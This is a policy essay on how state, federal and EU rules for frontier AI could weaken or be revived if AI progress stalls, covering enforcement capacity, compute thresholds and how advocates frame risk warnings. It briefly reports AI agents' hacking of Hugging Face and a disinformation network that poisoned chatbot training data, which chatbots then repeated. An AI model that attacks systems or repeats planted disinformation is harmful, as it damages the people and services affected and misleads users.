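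A federal statute would be a bigger threat than any of this. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the existing state laws. In November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

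Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in 2027, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and their House majority is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If a stall began next year, Congress would probably struggle to cancel or strengthen the state laws before 2029.

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia opposes a three-year federal override of state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A stall would weaken that argument. If systems had barely changed since 2027, a legislator might see little harm in stopping states from writing new rules for them.

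Frontier-model rules are also the ones states seem most willing to give up. The nation's governors want to keep control over how people use AI, but they agreed in November that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia takes a similar view of catastrophic risks. Federal oversight makes sense for dangers that cross borders, but it would replace several state laws with one federal law, and a single Congress could later stop funding its enforcement.

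### Weak enforcement

If AI progress stalls, officials could stop checking whether companies obey the EU's rules on general-purpose models, without changing the law, by moving the evaluation staff to other work. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, also by Stan.

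So far the Commission has been using its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers began. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarizes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them.

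American states have the same difficulty. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans but have no clear way to check that developers follow them, according to an alert from the law firm Akerman. Illinois will require independent audits every year. But according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), its penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU could fine a company €900 million if its turnover were €30 billion.

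Even a determined official can have trouble finding out what happened in an AI incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and will keep working with his office. If Bonta is right, a regulator with less public support would learn even less in a year with few incidents.

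CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general's claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both apply to businesses in general, so California could still sue a careless AI company even if it repealed all its AI laws. But such suits usually come after something has gone wrong, while frontier-model rules are meant to work before that happens.

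### When a company changes its own promise

Companies can drop voluntary commitments faster than governments can repeal laws. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

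The new condition is about competition, which was strong because AI was improving quickly. A stall might make the old promise easier to keep, since a company would give up little by pausing work that wasn't making progress. Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily after dropping the promise, delaying the training of its next models that autumn.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's permission. During a stall, each company could therefore make its own framework less demanding, and the law would then require less of it without a vote in the legislature.

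### Computing thresholds and cheaper models

Most frontier-model rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill all use 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Officials can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, and the threshold spares small companies. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

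Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a fall of nearly two-thirds a year. Suppose that the best model of 2027 takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, five times the American threshold, and that scaling then stalls. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need in later years if the requirement fell at roughly the estimated rate, and if it fell more slowly.

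| Year | Compute needed if it falls by half each year | Compute needed if it falls by two-thirds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ (below the American threshold) |
| 2030 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ (below the American threshold) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2031 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ (below the EU threshold too) |

Training also becomes more efficient while scaling is working, but the leading companies then use the savings to train better models, so the newest ones stay above the regulatory threshold. During a scaling stall, extra compute would bring little gain, so companies might train cheaper models instead. By 2029 or 2030, the world's best new models could fall outside the American rules.

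SB 53 would still apply to established companies, because it covers any developer that has ever trained a model above its computing threshold, but they would not have to publish a report on a new model below it. A newcomer that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under the law. SB 53 also does not count the computing power that a model uses to reason after its release, which the AI100 panel expects to be one of the main sources of future progress.

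Critics of regulation could fairly say that this does little harm, because by 2030 a model that matches the best of 2027 will be well understood, and people will have had three years to defend themselves against it. But many more groups could afford to build one, including some that would take no precautions. And if a new design ended the stall, the first model to use it might need so little compute that the rules wouldn't cover it.

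Legislators could lower the threshold or replace it with a test of capability. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them, and it might have lost interest by then. The EU could adapt more easily because the Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

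### Which rules a stall would expose

Opponents of a law will ask whether the grounds for it still hold. The California Legislature's *SB 53* begins by declaring that the state leads the world in AI, but its purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this includes a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern.

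| Law | Stated grounds | Main duties | Start | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Transparency for all; systemic risk for the largest, including both catastrophe and wide present harm | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; risk assessment for the largest | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Commission report due by August 2029 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, managed mainly through transparency | Safety framework; reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
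| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Yearly reports by a state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with outside verification | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly audits | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | State report with recommended updates |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three states' deadlines for reporting incidents.

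All of these laws can be justified without appealing to superintelligence. An AI system that shut down a hospital network could kill 50 people, and existing systems might already be capable of that. Legislators who no longer believed AI could cause extinction could keep the laws to guard against such cases. Bonta similarly dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" while suing OpenAI for ordinary carelessness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

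SB 53 also costs companies little to comply with. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, it is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and is limited to the transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection that his expert group recommended. During a stall, companies would have few new models to report on and would gain little by lobbying for repeal. Because the law has no expiry date, it would more likely remain in force but fall into disuse.

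Illinois's audits look more vulnerable. A large developer must pay for one every year even if it has released nothing new, and the duty doesn't start until 2028, so legislators could postpone it before anyone had seen its benefits. The act will also let companies meet some of its requirements by complying with federal ones that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the federal government later enforced those requirements weakly, the state's rules could weaken without Illinois officials noticing for some time.

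The three states' laws protect each other to some extent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have created a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all of them. A company that won repeal in California would still have to comply with the laws in New York and Illinois. Democrats govern all three states, and a stall in AI progress would not change that by itself.

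### The argument that a crash would help regulation

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, the activist Remmelt Ellen argues that a crash would make AI companies easier to restrict, which is nearly the opposite of a rollback. The companies would be short of money and their executives distracted, so they would struggle to resist organized efforts to do so. Ellen also expects journalists to turn on firms they had admired and the public to be furious about the wasted money and the harm.

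Ellen agrees, however, that risk advocates would lose credibility. He expects that once the money has gone, people will ridicule anyone who talks about powerful AI, and he wants donors to fund a separate movement led by experienced organizers. According to a similar argument from 2024, a broad coalition might win measures including limits on compute, protection for workers and liability for defective products, but rules against the risks of general AI would be harder to pass. The two predictions are therefore partly about different laws, and both could come true.

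The first premise is that companies without money lose political power. Ellen's readers doubted that a crash would weaken AI companies that much, because the companies can cut training spending quickly and a glut of unused chips would make computing cheap. Google also has other income, and a richer firm could buy a failing one. Ellen accepted some of this, but he also worried that researchers with cheap chips and less pressure to sell products might invent new designs.

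The industry also lost fights during the boom. The Senate voted against it 99–1, and in May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto. Politicians might even be more sympathetic to a poorer industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's projected deficit into a surplus. After a crash, a governor facing a deficit might feel free to punish the industry, but might just as easily fear driving away what was left of it.

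The second premise, public anger, is more convincing. A Gallup survey cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* found that 62% of Americans owned stocks in 2025, which weakens an objection from one of Ellen's readers that only investors, who are used to losing bets, would be outraged. Households could also end up paying for power lines built for abandoned data centers. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, expects a bailout to bring more polarization and perhaps "true populist movements".

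That anger would still have to produce rules on frontier models, and history gives only limited support for this. Congress passed major financial laws after the crash of 1929, the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and the crisis of 2008. These laws dealt with how investors had lost their money. After the dot-com crash, which came closer to what Ellen describes, a proposal to regulate the technology itself lost ground. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000, but a new chairman withdrew the request in October 2001. (He was also the appointee of a new president, so the crash may have had little to do with it.)

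There is no sign that falling share prices caused the lawsuits against AI companies in autumn 2026, although the timing appears to fit Ellen's theory. While AI shares were falling, consumer and online safety groups sued five leading companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. California sued OpenAI four days later. The falling prices didn't protect the companies, but the hacking that prompted California's suit happened in July, well before the market correction, and AI was still improving.

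### What would favor rollback or tightening

Frontier-model rules may be most at risk if AI progress stalls without a market crash. Scaling would no longer bring worthwhile gains, but companies would keep selling profitable products and could still afford lobbyists. Nobody would have lost their savings, and with few new models there might be few new incidents. Officials considered a slowdown in a scenario called "AI Disappoints" and thought it could make agreement easier but could also make regulation less of a priority. Without a crash, the second outcome seems more likely.

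Rules can be weakened after years without a crisis, as happened in American banking. In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It left most of the post-crisis law in place, and changing a threshold attracts less attention than a repeal. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that lighter supervision had contributed.

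Legislators are more likely to tighten rules on frontier models if existing AI systems keep causing visible harm. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would give them a reason to act that didn't depend on forecasts. A financial crash could add to the pressure for tighter rules if ordinary people lost money and a coalition had a bill ready. Without visible harm from AI systems, though, a crash would more likely lead to rules on bailouts, electricity prices and corporate accounts.

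The rules would be easier to weaken if a stall came early. If it began in 2027, Illinois's legislators could delay the audits before companies had spent much on them. By 2030, developers would have hired compliance staff and auditors would have revenue to protect. Established companies might even defend the rules by then, since newcomers would find them harder to afford.

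## Mobilizing again if progress resumes

If AI progress resumed after several quiet years, governments would quickly need the rules and testing bodies that had survived the stall, and probably some new ones. Somebody would have to notice the change and convince officials that it was real. The officials would then have to make time for it, and they could do little without trained staff and legal powers. A stall could make all of these steps harder, even if nobody accused the advocates of raising a false alarm.

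### From a test result to a government decision

Renewed progress might be hard to notice because fewer people would be looking for it. Organizations that test AI have to keep writing harder tests as models improve. If new models all scored about the same, donors would see little reason to pay for new tests, and the existing ones could be out of date when progress resumed. A breakthrough might also come from a small laboratory whose new design used too little computing power to fall under reporting rules. During the stall, companies would probably have announced several breakthroughs that came to nothing, so a real one might not stand out.

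People outside the AI industry might be the first to notice the effects of renewed progress. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a set of rules for international alerts on ten incidents. In one, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation in the material that AI models learn from. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered this without data from the AI systems' own monitoring. They would still be at work during a stall, but they look for misuse, and a sudden gain in AI ability might not lead to any for months.

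Anyone who noticed that AI progress had resumed would need officials to believe them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that it has. A government tester would report progress 90% of the time if it had resumed and 5% of the time if it hadn't. The tester's report should raise the official's estimate to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. An advocate would also report real progress 90% of the time, but the official thinks this advocate reports progress half the time when there is none. The advocate's report should raise the estimate only to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.475), or about 9%.

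The best people to announce that progress had resumed would be those who had said during the stall that AI was barely improving. METR could earn trust by publishing results that showed little progress year after year, if it could find donors to fund the work. A skeptic like Gary Marcus might already have that trust. Engineers at AI companies would probably know first, but officials would suspect them of wanting to raise their company's share price.

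Officials who believed the news might still be slow to act. The legislators and civil servants who had learned about AI in the 2020s would have moved to other jobs, and their successors would have other emergencies. Even with Ebola, which health officials had known about for decades, the WHO hesitated for about two months in 2014.

Trained staff would be easier to replace than legal powers. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into a safety institute by November. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A law that nobody had enforced for years would still be worth keeping, because officials could start enforcing it much sooner than a legislature could pass a new one.

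Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months after progress resumes. A government that takes 18 months to respond would face systems that can complete tasks eight times as long as when progress resumed. If the stall had weakened its institutions enough to delay the response by another year, the tasks would be 32 times as long.

Small losses at each step would also compound. If noticing, believing, making time and having the means to act each had an 80% chance of happening soon enough, the chance of all four would be about 41%. If a stall only reduced the chance that officials believed the messenger, to 40%, the total would fall to about 20%. If it instead reduced all four chances to 60%, the total would fall to about 13%, so advocates who worry only about their reputations may be neglecting most of the problem. The four chances aren't really independent, since officials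 who pay attention will also hire more people to look.

### Whether attention comes back

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the best-known account of how the public loses interest in an unsolved problem, a five-stage process he called the issue-attention cycle.

| Stage | What happens, according to Downs | Possible match in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't | Before 2023 |
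| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events alarm people, who expect a quick solution | The open letter and safety summit of 2023 |
| Realizing the cost | People learn that a solution would take money and sacrifices | The veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Gradual decline of interest | People get discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored | The Paris summit of 2025 |
| Post-problem | Attention stays low, with occasional revivals | Not reached, unless the alarm of 2026 was a revival |

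Interest can fall in this way without a false alarm. People who stop paying attention to AI during a stall might still believe everything the advocates told them but have moved on to another problem.

The cycle fits officials better than the public. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the word "safety" does not appear in that year's statement on AI by the G7 group of rich democracies. Jedidiah Bracy's *AI risks are here* describes a "regulatory winter" that began to thaw as governments turned to cybersecurity. Public concern hardly changed in the meantime. Chris McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but notes that it didn't appear in Gallup's latest poll on the most important issues. People can dislike AI for years without giving it much thought, and many may never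 have reached the stage of alarmed discovery.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These usually hurt only a minority of people and arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority. They also weren't exciting, or no longer were. AI has powerful beneficiaries and has so far done serious harm to few people, but in 2026 it was exciting. A stall would remove much of that excitement, so Downs's description would then fit AI better.

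He thought a problem that has been through the cycle nearly always gets more attention afterward, on average, than one the public has never discovered, and that the institutions governments create when attention peaks almost always persist. One of his examples was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced it less than three years after his article appeared and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the office's programs, such as Head Start, still exist.

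*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. On average, this activity was 66% higher after a policy area's busiest decade than before it. But in transportation it rose only from about 20 changes a decade to 22, and in housing, which peaked in the 1940s, it was no higher afterwards. Although these figures include closures, governments did tend to create more new organizations after the peak than before it, and replacements made up a larger share of the later changes. The American safety institute, which has been renamed twice in three years, fits that pattern.

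The environmental movement, Downs's main example, kept more support than a simple reading of the cycle would suggest. *The Countryside in 1980* (Clifford and Lowe, 1980) reports that widespread alarm had subsided in Britain but support for the movement remained strong. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, later wrote that she had watched the media go through two full cycles of alarm and backlash over the environment and expected another. In her account, reporters seek out extremists and put their most dramatic statements in headlines, then find doubters once everyone is scared.

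The campaign against nuclear weapons may be a better comparison, because the war it warned about never happened. Mass protest faded after the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963. Then in 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand members to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s, and in June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York. The campaigners had regained their audience after sixteen fairly quiet years. But they had the advantage that everyone knew the weapons still existed and that governments were adding to them, whereas a new AI design might be visible only in a company's test results.

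### When an incident does the persuading

An attack or accident could bring attention back without anyone having to trust the advocates. *Changing Homeland Security* applies Downs's stages to terrorism. Americans mostly ignored warnings about terrorism for almost 20 years before September 11, 2001. By 2005 their interest was close to the post-problem stage, but the London bombings that July revived their alarm. The article predicted that attention would soon fade again if there were no more attacks.

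Advocates would have little time to write a law while people were still alarmed, so legislators would tend to pass whatever someone had already drafted. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after September 11, and it included surveillance powers that officials had sought in the 1990s and failed to get. Many Americans later thought it had gone too far, which is a reason to doubt that a crisis would produce good rules.

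An incident and renewed progress may also come at different times. During the stall, existing AI systems could shut down a hospital network, and governments might respond with rules on hacking that did nothing to prepare for more capable AI. Or a much better system could appear and behave well for a year. Advocates would then have only test results to show, and would still need officials to trust them. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the attacks lead to strict laws, but only after the dangerous models have spread.

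Sometimes nobody can be sure that AI caused an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes a near miss involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI had helped.

Even a clear warning, such as a small disaster, might not slow the companies down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. If a small disaster convinces both that a large one would be worse than they had thought, leading and following become less attractive by the same amount, so both have as much reason to lead as before. A company that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's will race harder. For example, if it believes the chance of disaster is 10% if it wins and 15% if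 its rival wins, doubling the harm from a disaster doubles the safety benefit it sees in winning. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making companies liable for the harm.

The events of 2026 partly contradict the model. OpenAI and Anthropic held back after that summer's attacks, although no new liability law had forced them to. But these steps were limited, and the companies remained competitors.

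*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats much of this as unfinished research, including which warnings would matter to which decision makers, what emergency plan companies and the US government should have, and how researchers could stage convincing demonstrations under controlled conditions. A demonstration would be much safer than a disaster. But if advocates staged it, skeptics would say they had arranged the result, so it would require trust that a real attack would not.

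Some opposition to AI doesn't depend on AI risk advocates. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organizing against data centers over issues such as water use and electricity bills, and such opposition stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025. These groups could be useful allies while construction continues. But if scaling stalled, companies would presumably build fewer data centers, and many of the groups might disband before progress resumed.

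### Hedged and confident warnings

The advocate who searched in 2024 for failed predictions of AI catastrophe, and found none, still advised others to emphasize their uncertainty. On this view, people who propose strict rules should say that the rules guard against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one. Advocates should also put less effort into forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive. They can argue for plans that would work if it came by 2027 while admitting that it might take much longer.

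A reader objected that it is very hard to get urgent political action with hedged language, because people in everyday politics don't talk that way. The reader thought overconfidence damages an advocate's credibility only with technical experts, and that the public and policymakers matter more now. The reader also doubted that humanity could get through the arrival of superintelligence without anyone being accused of crying wolf.

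Another commenter in the discussion put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 90% and argued that very few people would go ahead at those odds, though many would if the chance were "only" 10%. The commenter was willing to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived, since one-in-ten outcomes aren't so uncommon. Someone replied that people who accept a 10% risk may be rational and just care less about the distant future, in which case better wording would not win them over.

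The claim that only experts notice overconfidence is doubtful. Leicht says that officials check old memos, and a White House adviser declared the idea of imminent AGI proven wrong after one disappointing model. The critics have a stronger case on urgency, because a warning with too many qualifications may get no response, and advocates gain little by protecting credibility they never use.

But a probability can be alarming. Evan Hubinger's estimate and Jacob Coxon's "could" drew much attention in September 2026, though their wording may not have mattered much because the summer's hacking had already frightened people. In experiments, too, people generally did best when they got a probability together with a recommendation.

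MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by Nate Soares, urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. Soares thinks listeners are very good at noticing embarrassment. In his view, officials tend to treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the advocate seems ashamed of it, and as an obvious and serious threat if the advocate treats it that way. Some readers doubted that advocates sound embarrassed when they talk to elected officials.

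This advice is about how advocates state their views, and they can follow it without giving a date or a high estimate of the risk. An advocate who thinks the risk is 10% can say so without apologizing. One who believes it is 90% has more trust to lose, but could at least leave out the date and say that the risk is 90% if AI gains a specified capability.

### Preparing without knowing whether a stall will come

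A conditional warning is more useful if it names a test for whether its condition has been met. For example, an advocate might say that the government should restrict access to an AI system within a month if the system can break into a well-defended network in an official test without human help. That warning would remain valid through a stall of any length, and officials would know what to do when progress resumed.

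*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something similar as a legal duty. A developer would argue that its system is acceptably safe for national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would contain it and then strengthen the country's defenses. Officials would respond to events they had defined beforehand, so they wouldn't need to trust anyone's forecast.

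If AI kept improving quickly, this approach could waste time. A threshold gives governments an excuse to wait until a system crosses it, when they may have only weeks left to act. A lower threshold would give them more time but cause more false alarms. People can also abandon a conditional commitment before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it removed that commitment in 2026.

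Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, proposed in mid-2025 that advocates stop and reconsider in January 2028 if the situation still felt basically the same. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he compared this to a stop-loss order, which sells a share if its price falls to a set level. He accepted that the danger was real but suspected that some advocates' feeling of doom came partly from old private distress. He wrote that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking slowly into quicksand, it leaves them exhausted and scared as well as trapped.

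One critic replied that 2028 was much too early for a review. Most people the critic knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so a review in 2028 would make no sense for about 80% of registered predictions. The critic suggested watching for the point when more spending no longer produced better AI without a large increase in chip production or new algorithms. Others expected both sides to claim in 2028 that events had proved them right.

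Smith's condition is also vague. The situation has felt different from mid-2025 since the hacking of 2026, and a stall that began next year wouldn't change that, so the review is arguably already unnecessary. But he also wanted people to reconsider if the warnings kept getting more dire without a catastrophe, and that could still be true in January 2028. A better review would use each forecaster's own numbers. Someone who gives a 70% chance of fully automated AI research by 2032 could promise to publish a new estimate in 2033 if it hasn't happened, and say now roughly how much they would expect to lower it.

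If progress continued, a shared review date in 2028 could lead advocates to relax just as the danger was growing. Smith asked them only to reconsider, so they could look at the evidence and carry on, but a legislator who disliked a bill in 2027 could cite the date as a reason to delay it. Reviews on each forecaster's own schedule would have very few drawbacks.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce the risks of AI and also serve another government aim. For example, a team that monitors AI for dangers can also spot trends that help the economy, and a country that prepares for AI-enabled attacks on its infrastructure will be better able to recognize early signs of something worse. She insists that the other aim must be genuine. She also wants advocates to have blueprints ready for rules that governments would reject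 today but might want after an incident.

If the institutes also worked on less dangerous problems, they could keep some trained staff through a stall and still notice if progress resumed. But if AI never stalled, they would have spent much of their effort on those lesser problems. Suppose an institute with 100 researchers puts 60 on fraud, ordinary hacking and technical standards, and 40 on controlling much more capable systems. An institute that put all 100 on future systems would make faster progress on the problem that most worries advocates, but after a few years of stall it might have no researchers left, while the mixed institute kept its 60.

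Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, gives another reason to prepare policies early. He argues that once an AI issue becomes politically prominent, the outcome depends on the public's mood about prices, jobs or big technology companies, and the details of policy suffer. He would rather have specialists and the industry settle technical rules quietly, and give politicians workable ideas on the issues that are bound to become prominent. He admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with delaying the public's say. A stall might allow this quiet work, but AI companies would have less reason to compromise if they no longer feared that the public would soon demand something worse.

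Leicht's advice for the period after a bubble bursts is to "do nothing". He thinks people whose influence rested on bold claims about AI should keep a low profile until the conversation picks up again, because every public appearance would remind officials of their old claims. Repeatedly pointing out that they had never ruled out a crash, and had predicted only that some technical trend would continue, might be accurate but would sound pedantic. He also thinks it is too late to start hedging once talk of a bubble has begun, because skeptics will quote the hedges as evidence that the collapse is coming.

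A commentator could follow this advice fairly easily, but a charity that went quiet for five years would probably lose its donors and staff. It would also give up the chance to earn trust by honestly reporting that nothing was happening. Silence also leaves others to explain why a forecast failed.

The advice would do the most harm if AI kept improving through a crash, which Leicht expects. METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic in the middle of the market correction. Advocates who had gone quiet because of falling share prices would have said nothing about it. Leicht might well make an exception for new measurements, since he was mainly warning people against defending their old claims. After a crash, advocates could reasonably publish their results and answer officials' questions without arguing about who was right in 2025.
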